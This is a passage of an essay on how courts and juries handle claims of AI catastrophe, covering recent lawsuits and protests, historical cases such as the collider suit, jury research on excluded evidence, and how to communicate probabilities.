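On 18 May, after 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge didn't have to follow its verdict, but she accepted it at once. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

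Musk's side wanted the extinction testimony and lost, but we can't infer that the testimony would have helped. The jury decided only whether Musk had missed a three-year deadline, which has nothing to do with the danger of AI. It never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Jurors frightened by Musk's warnings might conceivably have been lenient about the deadline, but the judge could have overruled them, and her comment suggests that she would have.

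The trial also had no second jury that heard the same evidence plus Russell's full opinion, as a mock-jury experiment would. Musk had already told jurors that AI could kill everyone, so the trial doesn't even show how a jury decides when it hears nothing about extinction. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* said it was unclear how the jurors would have ruled on the main questions if they had reached them.

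### The chained door

In June 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who belongs to the protest group Stop AI. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on 22 February 2025 and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. Kaufmyn and others refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chains. Prosecutors charged her with interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

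Kaufmyn planned to use the necessity defence, the claim that breaking the law was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. In California, a defendant who uses it must prove six points, each to the standard of more likely than not. Some are much harder than others for someone who blocks an AI company's door:

| What the defendant must prove | How it applies to the blockade |
|---|---|
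| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm | Extinction might be years away, or might never happen |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | She could have protested on the sidewalk or lobbied officials |
| Her act created no greater danger than the one she was avoiding | A locked door is a small danger beside extinction |
| She believed the act was necessary | Her public statements suggest that she did |
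| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Blocking one entrance would hardly slow AI development |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Protesters did not build the AI systems |

A high probability of catastrophe isn't enough to satisfy this test. A defendant who proved that AI had a 50% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 could still lose because the danger wasn't immediate or because she had lawful ways to oppose it. Kaufmyn did claim that the danger was close, saying before the trial that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

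On 30 April 2026, the day Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Russell's testimony, a California appeal court made the necessity defence harder for protesters to use. The defendant was an animal rights activist who had entered poultry farms. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained groups of protesters well in advance. The court thought this preparation undermined the claim that they had faced an emergency and had no choice. It was also concerned that the defendant had not used a legal procedure for reporting animal cruelty. Protesters who bring a chain and padlock to an office will probably have the same difficulty, because they have also prepared in advance.

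But the court also reversed two of the activist's convictions. It held that the trial judge should have let him argue that he honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made his actions legal. Such a mistake can be a defence to crimes that require a specific intent, such as trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn was also charged with.

### Did the jury consider necessity?

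When Kaufmyn's trial began, the judge had not yet decided whether to allow the necessity defence. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, had tried to make Sam Altman testify, but the court quashed the subpoena in December. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence, and less if he didn't.

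Russell then appeared as an expert witness, as he had in Oakland. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Kaufmyn was surprised by the verdict "given the testimony we had" from him. Her remark strongly suggests that he supported her concerns about AI, but the article doesn't describe what he told the jury about extinction. The Israeli news report *הראשונה בעולם* (ynet, 2026) says Kaufmyn's fears did not convince the jury that she was justified in breaking the law.

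Both reports suggest, but don't establish, that jurors considered the necessity defence, since an AI expert's testimony would have little bearing on who padlocked a door. Judge Michael Begert may have let Russell testify about whether Kaufmyn's beliefs were sincere, or heard his evidence and then decided it was too weak for the jury to consider the defence. So it is still uncertain whether he instructed the jury on necessity.

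Even if it did, the verdict wouldn't show that jurors thought AI catastrophe was far-fetched. Jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, and they could have believed everything Russell said but convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved a few feet and carried on protesting. A Canadian judge openly drew a similar distinction in a trial of climate activists in Nanaimo. EHN's *Climate activists convicted in court despite urgency of climate change* reports that the judge accepted that climate change was an existential threat but not that it was an imminent danger that could excuse a crime.

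The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, but Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI.

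### Suing before the disaster

The Musk and Kaufmyn cases were about things people had already done, but on 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to prevent something that hasn't happened. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models.

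Their suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice without waiting for a catastrophe.

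However, private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have already lost money or property because of the practice. The possibility that everyone will die doesn't count as such a loss. The four nonprofits may have another way to qualify, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it has diverted its own resources to fight the practice. If they do, their suit could depend at first on how they spent their staff's time.

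The plaintiffs also rely on harm that AI has already done. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they cite documented cyberattacks by AI systems alongside company leaders' warnings that the technology might someday destroy humanity. The complaint refers to products "that could kill us all", but the title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) goes on to name bioweapons and cyberattacks. Real incidents give a judge evidence to examine besides forecasts. They may also be more persuasive, as they seemed to be in Engagious' focus groups.

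These plaintiffs are using AI leaders' warnings against their companies, much as the Los Angeles jury held General Motors' own risk analysis against it. Courts generally let one side use the other's statements as evidence. The companies will find it awkward to call the danger fanciful when their executives have described it in public. Altman, for example, has said the worst case would be "lights out for all of us".

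But a warning is better evidence that a company knew about a possible danger than that the danger is likely. Altman described how bad the worst case would be, but not how probable it is. Executives who do give probabilities base them on personal judgment, as Russell did. OpenAI could therefore repeat its argument against Russell and say that nobody, including its own chief executive, has a scientific basis for such numbers.

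A single judge would probably decide these claims without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury trial under the Unfair Competition Law. Like a juror, the judge would be a layperson on AI, but would have to give reasons that a higher court can review. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Lawyers are sceptical that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

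### A black hole near Geneva

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN had built near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. They based their case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions.

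Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit that September without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the collider's cost, and had no control over how CERN ran it. She concluded that American involvement was too small to count as a major federal action, so the court had no power to hear the case.

In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an actual injury or a credible threat of one. The defendant must have caused that injury or threat, and the court must be able to remedy it. The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" wasn't enough. They added that the destruction of the Earth would in no way be attributable to the government's failure to write an environmental report.

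This was the closest any of the five courts came to assessing how likely a catastrophe was, but the judges held only that Wagner had alleged too little to begin a case. They didn't estimate a probability or examine the physics. Federal courts don't reject every claim of remote danger. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change and wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". It helped that Massachusetts was a state and was already losing coastline to rising seas.

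The nonprofits suing the AI companies are in a better position than Wagner was. The companies control the work the nonprofits want to stop, and federal standing rules don't bind California's courts. The nonprofits still have to show a present loss, but they don't have to show that extinction is close.

### How a judge might assess the physics

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asks what a court should have done if it had reached the substance of the collider case. He argues that the usual methods fail. A judge can't check the physics herself, and nearly everyone who can has professional ties to the field whose largest experiment is being challenged. Cost-benefit analysis is little help when the possible loss is the whole planet, because even a tiny probability of that loss can outweigh any benefit.

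Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and institutions that produced the safety assessment. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is still changing, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether they were too ready to believe one another, and whether they had an interest in the answer. For the collider, she could consider how the safety argument changed over time. In 1999, physicists reviewing an earlier accelerator thought that such machines were far too weak to make black holes. By 2001, some theorists were predicting that the new collider might make many of them. According to a 2003 safety report, any black holes would evaporate almost at once. By 2008, physicists had added an argument that didn't depend on evaporation. The conclusion that the collider was safe stayed the same throughout.

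This pattern, which might seem suspicious, is also what we would expect if the collider was safe and physicists kept finding better ways to show it. The later arguments were stronger. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have been striking the Earth and denser stars for billions of years without destroying them.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use the collider to show why a very small estimate can be misleading. An estimate of one in a billion assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

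$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{disaster if sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{disaster if flawed})$$

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. A judge thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then adds 1 in 10 million to her estimate of the risk, a hundred times the report's figure, so her estimate depends mostly on her doubts about the report. She doesn't need to understand black holes to have such doubts, though she would have trouble justifying the particular figures.

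Johnson's questions also suit AI, where many of the best-informed experts work for the companies in court. But a judge would have to apply them to the people giving warnings too, since some have built careers on the danger or, like Musk, own a competitor. AI also has no equivalent of the natural evidence that cosmic rays provided about the collider's safety, and AI experts disagree far more about catastrophe than physicists did about the collider.

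### When fear is the injury

When she dismissed the collider suit, Gillmor quoted a Supreme Court decision about the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One of the plant's two reactors partly melted down in March 1979. The other was shut for refuelling at the time, and its owner, Metropolitan Edison, later wanted to restart it. People Against Nuclear Energy, a group of local residents, objected that a restart would damage their psychological health and their communities by making people live in fear of another accident. The group argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to study this harm under the same environmental law that Wagner and Sancho later used.

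The residents won in the appeals court, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously. It accepted that psychological harm can be real and that the law protects human health, but held that the law covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. The restart would create a risk, people would learn of it and become afraid, and the fear would make them ill. The Court considered this chain too long, because a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

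The justices also worried that agencies would have to spend money on psychiatric expertise they didn't otherwise need. Agencies would also struggle to distinguish people made ill by fear from people who simply opposed nuclear power. In the passage Gillmor quoted, the Court held that policy disagreements belonged in the political process.

The Court reasoned that the law didn't cover harm caused by fear of an accident, so even a claim based on well-founded fear would have failed. It didn't call the residents' fear irrational, which would have been hard to do four years after a nearby meltdown. Because the decision interpreted only one statute, it doesn't settle the disagreement between Sunstein and Slovic about how far officials should respond to dread.

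The ruling also leaves room for claims about the accident itself. The Court noted that the effects of an actual accident were "an entirely different case", and that the commission had studied several possible accidents before it first licensed the reactor. Someone made ill by worrying about AI would therefore get little help from this environmental law. Someone who wanted a federal agency to study what would happen if an AI system it was responsible for went out of control would have a better argument, if she could show that the agency's decision was a major federal action.

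## Does excluding or admitting the argument distort collective judgment?

A judge who keeps a claim of AI catastrophe from a jury is usually trying to protect the verdict, but excluding evidence can also lead jurors to the wrong one. A group's judgment is distorted if it differs from the one the group would reach by giving all the relevant evidence its proper weight. We can apply this test without knowing how likely AI catastrophe is, because it concerns how the group used the evidence. A jury that ignores half the evidence can therefore reach a distorted judgment even if its verdict happens to be right.

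The proper weight of some evidence is zero. How much the danger of AI should count depends on what the group has to decide:

| Dispute | What the decision depends on | The danger of AI is |
|---|---|---|
| A protester pleads necessity | Whether she acted to prevent a greater harm | At issue |
| Campaigners ask a court to stop an AI project | Whether the threatened harm justifies stopping it | At issue |
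| The victim of an AI accident sues for negligence | How likely the accident was and what preventing it would have cost | At issue |
| A donor says an AI charity broke its promises | What the founders promised and did | Background |
| A customer says an AI company broke a contract | What the contract required | Background |

Excluding evidence does more harm when jurors have to judge the danger itself. Suppose an AI company could have spent $1 billion to prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. Under Hand's formula, the company was negligent if the chance of the accident was above 1%. If the judge excludes all the expert evidence about that chance, the jurors still have to decide whether it was that high, but with no evidence from the trial to guide them. A juror who thinks AI is harmless will say no, and one who has read alarming headlines may say yes.

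When the danger of AI is only background to a case, jurors can reach a sound verdict without forming a view of it. The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI needed to know what the company's founders had promised, so it lost little when the judge excluded Stuart Russell's forecast of extinction.

A danger can be at issue when a trial starts and become background later, for example when a protester's necessity defence fails because she plainly had lawful ways to oppose an AI company.

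### Jurors fill the gaps

The usual case for exclusion assumes that jurors won't think about a subject if nobody mentions it. Diamond, Casper and Ostergren (1989), in *Blindfolding the Jury*, challenged that assumption with a survey of 192 registered voters in Illinois. American courts generally don't let jurors hear whether a defendant has insurance, in case they are generous with the insurer's money. The survey asked how much a driver should pay a pedestrian he had hit. It didn't mention insurance and these questions took only a few minutes, but 24% of the voters brought insurance up themselves. At that rate, the chance that a jury of six includes at least one such person is

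$$1 - 0.76^6 = 0.81$$

or 81%, and for a jury of twelve it is 96%. A juror who wrongly assumes that the driver is insured may award more than she would if she knew the truth. Diamond and her co-authors therefore reject the idea that a jury kept in the dark provides a neutral baseline.

Withholding information can leave jurors more frightened than the facts would. In the 1980s, several American states automatically sentenced some murderers to life without parole if the jury rejected death, but the defendant had no right to have the jury told this. One Illinois jury interrupted its deliberations to ask whether it could be sure that the man would never be free to harm anyone again. In a Gallup poll, support for the death penalty for murder fell from 72% to 56% when people could choose life without parole instead. Some jurors may therefore have voted for death because they feared the defendant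 would be released, which the law did not allow.

Excluding experts could have the same effect on a juror who already believes that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Hearing the AI experts' estimate of 3% would probably have calmed her.

Real juries also discuss subjects they have been told nothing about. The Arizona Supreme Court let researchers videotape civil jury deliberations, and 95% of the jurors agreed to take part (American Bar Foundation, 2007). *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (Vidmar and Diamond, 2001) used the first 40 of these cases to question whether silence about a subject keeps jurors from considering it. *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) later analysed 50 cases. Jurors discussed lawyers' fees in 34 of them and the parties' insurance in 31, apparently without realising that insurance was legally irrelevant.

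These conversations may not have changed many awards. Only one of the 50 juries openly added money to cover lawyers' fees. JD Supra describes an experiment by Edith Greene and colleagues in which 96% of 90 mock juries discussed insurance, fees or earlier settlements, but the discussion was not significantly linked to the size of the award. Some jurors wanted to add money and others to subtract it, so their errors may have cancelled out.

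Vidmar and Diamond recommend withholding a subject when jurors are unlikely to raise it themselves. By that test, a judge can safely leave human extinction out of a contract dispute. Leaving it out is less likely to work in a case about an AI accident, because many jurors will have heard the warnings or seen films about it.

The comparison with insurance is limited because a judge can find out whether a driver is insured and tell the jury, but nobody knows the true probability of AI catastrophe. Admitting experts would replace the jurors' guesses with better-informed estimates that still differ from one another.

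### How fear and a single number can mislead

Frightening evidence can influence how jurors interpret other evidence. Jonathan Casper and colleagues studied this by giving mock jurors lawsuits against police officers for illegal searches. What the police found shouldn't affect whether the search was legal, and the judge's instructions were to ignore it. *Blindfolding the Jury* reports that jurors who learned that the search had uncovered evidence of a crime still awarded damages less often, and in smaller amounts, than those who learned that it hadn't. They also remembered ambiguous testimony, such as how suspiciously the plaintiff had behaved, in ways that favoured the police.

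Jurors tend to turn the evidence into a story, and they can't easily remove a fact once it is part of that story. Diamond and colleagues therefore support exclusion in such cases, even though they criticise it elsewhere. If jurors had come to believe that OpenAI was endangering their children, they might have interpreted the founders' emails less charitably, without deciding to punish the company for the danger. A judge would find this effect hard to detect, though the argument extrapolates from searches to AI.

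An expert's number can also keep jurors' errors from cancelling out. Groups often estimate quantities better than individuals do because some members guess too high and others too low. Suppose six jurors each have a typical error of 12 percentage points. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 12/√6, or about 5 points. But if all six adopt an expert's figure that is 12 points too high, their average is also 12 points too high. Because they all agree, discussion is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

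Jurors' errors about AI are probably not independent even before the trial, since many people have seen the same films and headlines. Jurors also don't automatically defer to experts. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (Diamond and Casper) found that complex expert testimony didn't overpower jurors in a simulated price-fixing trial.

### Telling jurors to disregard it

Judges often try to avoid both problems with a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use evidence for only one purpose or to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively eliminate this influence. Evidence had extra influence if one side objected to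 it and the judge then admitted it. A judge can avoid that by hearing objections without the jury present, as Gonzalez Rogers did with Russell's testimony.

The meta-analysis also suggests that jurors comply better when the judge gives a reason. The kind of reason mattered in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997). *Effective?* (2019) quotes its finding that jurors complied when the excluded evidence lacked credibility but not when the judge excluded it on a technicality.

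Jurors would be most likely to ignore a forecast of human extinction from AI if the judge told them it was unreliable. But if she excluded it only because it was irrelevant, calling it unreliable would give jurors a false reason and take a side in a dispute among experts. Telling them her real reason, that the forecast has no bearing on the case, may be less effective.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four additions to the standard instruction to disregard evidence in a simulated murder trial. Researchers made jurors suspicious about the evidence, gave them a substantive reason to disregard it, asked them to commit to doing so, and asked them to advise future jurors. The four together lowered the conviction rate. The standard instruction alone made no significant difference in either of the study's two experiments, although the researchers acknowledge that the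 evidence itself may not have had its expected effect.

The conviction rate fell below that of the comparison groups, which included people who had never heard the evidence. The package may have made jurors more lenient instead of restoring the verdict they would otherwise have reached. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports that a detailed warning about human memory made mock jurors rely less on weak eyewitness evidence, but didn't make them better at distinguishing it from strong evidence. A warning about AI forecasts could likewise lower every juror's estimate, however good the forecast was.

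Some instructions fail because jurors don't take them in. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors. Only 6.5% mentioned the warning when they summarised the instructions, and when asked directly, a quarter said they didn't remember it.

How unusual the evidence is also matters. In two experiments reported in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009), mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was ordinary but not when it was unusual. A prediction that everyone will die would be highly unusual testimony, so jurors may struggle to ignore it.

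Evidence from real civil trials looks less worrying. In 13 of the taped Arizona cases, Diamond and colleagues examined 234 objections that the judge had upheld. Only 12 involved distinctive information that might have influenced the jury, and the researchers found no sign that jurors regularly misused what they were supposed to ignore. Usually the objection stopped the witness from answering, or the jury heard the same information through admissible evidence. Experimenters, by contrast, choose evidence that should be hard to forget. Testimony about extinction is probably more like the evidence in those experiments than the evidence in an ordinary car accident case.

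### The jury that heard about the climate

In a climate trial near Seattle, jurors heard days of testimony about a catastrophe and then couldn't use it. On 2 September 2014, five activists entered the Delta rail yard in Everett and chained themselves to a tripod they had put up over the tracks. Prosecutors charged the "Delta 5" with trespass and with obstructing or delaying a train. At their trial in January 2016, Judge Anthony Howard let them call experts in support of a necessity defence. Judge Mann's appeal opinion in *State of Washington v. Abigail C. Brockway* (2018) records that a retired professor of chemistry and oceanography explained how fossil fuels affect the climate. A policy researcher and a physician described the dangers of oil trains.

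Howard accepted that the activists had shown three of the four parts of Washington's necessity defence. They reasonably believed they had to act, they hadn't caused the harm they wanted to prevent, and that harm was greater than the harm of trespassing. But he ruled that no reasonable juror could find that they had no legal alternative. Several had lobbied officials or run for office, and they planned to continue their political work. He therefore refused to instruct the jury on necessity.

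Accounts differ about what the judge told jurors to do with the expert testimony. The appeal opinion mentions only his refusal to give the necessity instruction. Seattle Weekly reported that he told jurors to disregard all the expert testimony, and The Daily Herald's *Activists who blocked oil trains in Everett may appeal verdict* likewise says they weren't allowed to consider it. Ahearn's *Oil Train Blockade Activists Declare Win Despite Trespass Convictions* (2016) says he told them not to consider the necessity defence. On every account, jurors weren't allowed to acquit on the ground that the blockade was necessary.

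The six jurors convicted all five defendants of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing a train. Three jurors then talked with the defendants outside the courtroom, and some exchanged hugs. One of the three, Sue McGowan, said it was "hard to take the emotion out of it" but that she had to uphold the law, according to The Stranger's *The Delta 5 Verdict Is In*. The foreman repeated arguments about oil trains that he had heard that week. *Jury in Delta 5 Climate Case Splits Decision, Shares Sympathy With Protesters* (2016), from the Climate Disobedience Center, which supported the activists, says these three jurors would have acquitted on both charges if Howard had given the necessity instruction. Seattle Weekly attributes that view to only one juror, and only secondhand.

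The testimony clearly stayed in some jurors' minds, yet they convicted people they sympathised with, so they seem to have followed the judge on the trespass charge. We can't tell whether sympathy explains the acquittal on the other charge, because jurors may have doubted that the activists delayed anything. The Daily Herald describes a long oil train standing idle near the blockade.

If sympathy produced the acquittal, that verdict was distorted under the law as Howard applied it. But the trespass conviction was the distorted verdict if Howard was wrong about the legal alternatives, because jurors could not weigh relevant evidence. The appeal court agreed with Howard. Washington's appeal judges later disagreed about when a protester has run out of legal alternatives, and the question reached the state's highest court in the *Reverend George Taylor* case, which concerned another rail protest.

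Excluding the evidence doesn't make the outcome predictable either. The activist Ken Ward, who had shut a valve on an oil pipeline, said he couldn't offer "whole swaths of climate science" at his 2017 trial. Willamette Week's *Trial of Oregon Climate Change Activist Ends in Hung Jury* (2017) reports that the jury still couldn't agree on a verdict. At a second trial, the judge again excluded his necessity evidence, and the jury convicted him of burglary. The Washington Court of Appeals (2019) reversed the conviction because the exclusion had prevented him from presenting his defence.

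In 2008, an English jury that was free to weigh the harm of climate change acquitted six activists who had tried to shut down a coal-fired power station, according to Carbon Brief's *Heathrow 13*. The charges and the law differed too much from trial to trial to show whether hearing such evidence helps protesters.

### Six jurors and one witness

An invented example shows how testimony can bring jurors together or push them all in one direction. Before the trial, six jurors' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 50%. In one version, an expert puts the chance at 3% and each juror moves halfway towards that figure. In the other, the expert gives no figure but describes some evidence, and every juror thinks this evidence would be four times as probable if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. If p is a juror's original estimate and q her new one, Bayes' rule multiplies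 her odds by four:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 4 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who started at 50% had odds of 1 to 1. They become 4 to 1, which is 80%.

| Before the trial | After hearing the 3% figure | After hearing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 4% | 17% |
| 15% | 9% | 41% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 80% |
| Average: 17% | 10% | 34% |

The 3% figure narrows the gap between the most and least worried jurors from about 50 percentage points to 25. It lies within their original range, so it raises the two lowest estimates and lowers the other four. The evidence raises every estimate and widens the gap to about 80 points. If the verdict depended on whether each juror put the risk above 10%, three jurors would have said yes before the trial, two after hearing the figure, and four after hearing the evidence.

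Jurors can also converge on a bad estimate. If the expert had said 60%, moving halfway to that figure would again have halved the gap between the jurors' estimates, but every estimate would have risen, the lowest from 0.1% to 30%. A judge who saw only that the jurors agreed more closely couldn't tell whether the expert had informed or misled them.

A shift in one direction can be warranted. If the jurors hadn't heard the evidence before and it deserved the weight they gave it, their average should have doubled, and excluding the evidence would have distorted the verdict. But if they had all seen it on the news and already allowed for it, the whole increase would be a distortion, because they would have counted the evidence twice.

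Without testimony, the jurors keep their original estimates, so the verdict depends partly on which six people the court happened to pick.

### When nobody can exclude anything

The case against exclusion is stronger for public debate than for most trials, because no judge filters what voters hear and the danger of AI is always at issue when voters decide how strictly to regulate it. Exclusion would also be almost impossible, because posts like Jacob Coxon's reach people directly. A newspaper that refused to cover extinction would mostly leave its readers to learn about it elsewhere.

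Trying to silence a warning might also draw attention to it. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* suggests that a lawyer's objection can make testimony seem more important by showing jurors that the lawyer is worried. People might react the same way if a company or government tried to suppress a claim about AI, though a courtroom objection is much milder than censorship.

However, admitting everything is riskier in public than in court. Unlike a juror, a voter may never see a reply to the first frightening post she reads. In the AI Impacts polls, whether people saw counterarguments may have determined whether their estimates rose or fell. Nobody tells the voter which questions the danger is relevant to, either. She might oppose a chatbot that helps doctors with paperwork because she has read that a future system could kill everyone.

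An electorate is much larger than a jury, but a larger group cancels out only errors that differ from person to person. If millions of voters rely on the same misleading headline, averaging their views won't correct the error. But voters can hear a reply next month and vote differently at the next election, whereas a jury normally decides once.

### Between silence and a free hand

A judge can admit only part of the evidence, as Gonzalez Rogers did with Russell's, or admit it for only one purpose. For example, she could have let jurors consider the shared fear of extinction only to understand why the founders chose a nonprofit. Such a limit works best when the danger of AI is background to the case, because jurors who must decide whether AI is dangerous can't set the danger aside.

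Explaining the reason for the limit should help. In American antitrust cases, the judge automatically triples the damages the jury awards. In the Illinois survey, 60% of voters supported this rule when they first heard it, compared with 75% of those who had also learned its purpose. Diamond and Casper likewise found that mock jurors were more likely to follow instructions that came with reasons. The wording also has to be clear. When Diamond's team gave 21 students a traditional instruction on tripling, only 10 understood that the judge would triple the award.

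When the danger is in dispute, each side can call its own expert, and lawyers can ask the witnesses how they reached their figures. This questioning may help jurors more than a pretrial ruling on whether to admit the testimony. Judges are not always well equipped to make that ruling. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* cites a survey in which very few judges understood error rates and falsifiability, two ideas central to the *Daubert* test.

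Parties choose expert witnesses who help their case, and these witnesses may hold extreme views. Suppose one expert gave Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and another said the chance of AI catastrophe was practically zero. A juror who averaged the two would feel that she had been fair to both sides, but her estimate of about 50% would be ten times the median among AI researchers.

The parties can also agree on a statement for the judge to read. In Musk's case, the statement might have been, "Some of OpenAI's founders feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity. You do not need to decide whether they were right." That would have given the jurors most of what they needed from Russell, with much less risk of frightening them. But a party that benefits from the jurors' fear has a reason to refuse. In a case where the danger is at issue, the two sides might still agree on a list of published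 estimates, with a plain description of who gave each one and what event it refers to.

Finally, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert. That expert works for neither side, but jurors may trust a supposedly neutral witness too much, so a mistake by the expert could mislead all of them. It may also be hard to find an expert whom both sides accept. Field found that AI experts fall into two clusters with opposed views of the technology, so the judge's choice of expert could determine which answer jurors hear.

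A panel would reduce this problem. In the 1990s, a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists from different fields to review the evidence. A similar panel on AI could include people from both clusters. It could report the range of expert estimates and why the experts disagree, without recommending a single figure. In the invented jury, that would give the jurors at 0.1% and 50% grounds to reconsider without asking all six to adopt the same number. Rule 706 also lets the judge decide whether to tell jurors that the court chose the experts, and jurors who aren't told might be less likely to defer to them.

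## How can the risk be communicated without misleading people?

A court-appointed panel that agreed on a range of estimates would still have to put that range into words. Like journalists and campaigners who write about AI catastrophe, it might want people to form an accurate belief about the risk, or it might want them to act, for example by calling a senator. We would test the first aim by asking people what event an estimate refers to, roughly how large it is and how well supported it is, and the second by counting how many people act. A leaflet that falsely called extinction certain might draw more people to a meeting than an accurate table of estimates would.

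### Words and numbers together

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, in which "likely" means above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. One group had no help, another could consult the panel's table of definitions, and a third saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". The third group's answers matched the definitions best.

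Budescu, Por and colleagues later studied 25 samples of lay people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Without numbers, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so "very unlikely" sounded too probable and "very likely" not probable enough. Adding numerical ranges helped here too.

Words alone would work even less well for AI catastrophe. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% and a one-in-a-billion chance. In a paper for an IPCC (2016) meeting in Oslo, Budescu proposed giving each term a default range and letting authors narrow it when they had enough data, as in "likely (65%–75%)". Writers on AI could pair words with numbers in the same way, though they would rarely have enough data to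 narrow the range.

### Making small chances comparable

Risks written as "1 in X" are also hard to compare, because the smaller risk has the larger number. In this format, the superforecasters' estimate is 1 in 263 and the AI experts' is 1 in 33. With the same denominator, they become 3.8 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000.

In 1999, David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked 633 women which of two medical risks was greater. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, compared with 56% when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. Mixing denominators can reverse people's judgments. Kimihiko Yamagishi reported in 1997 that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

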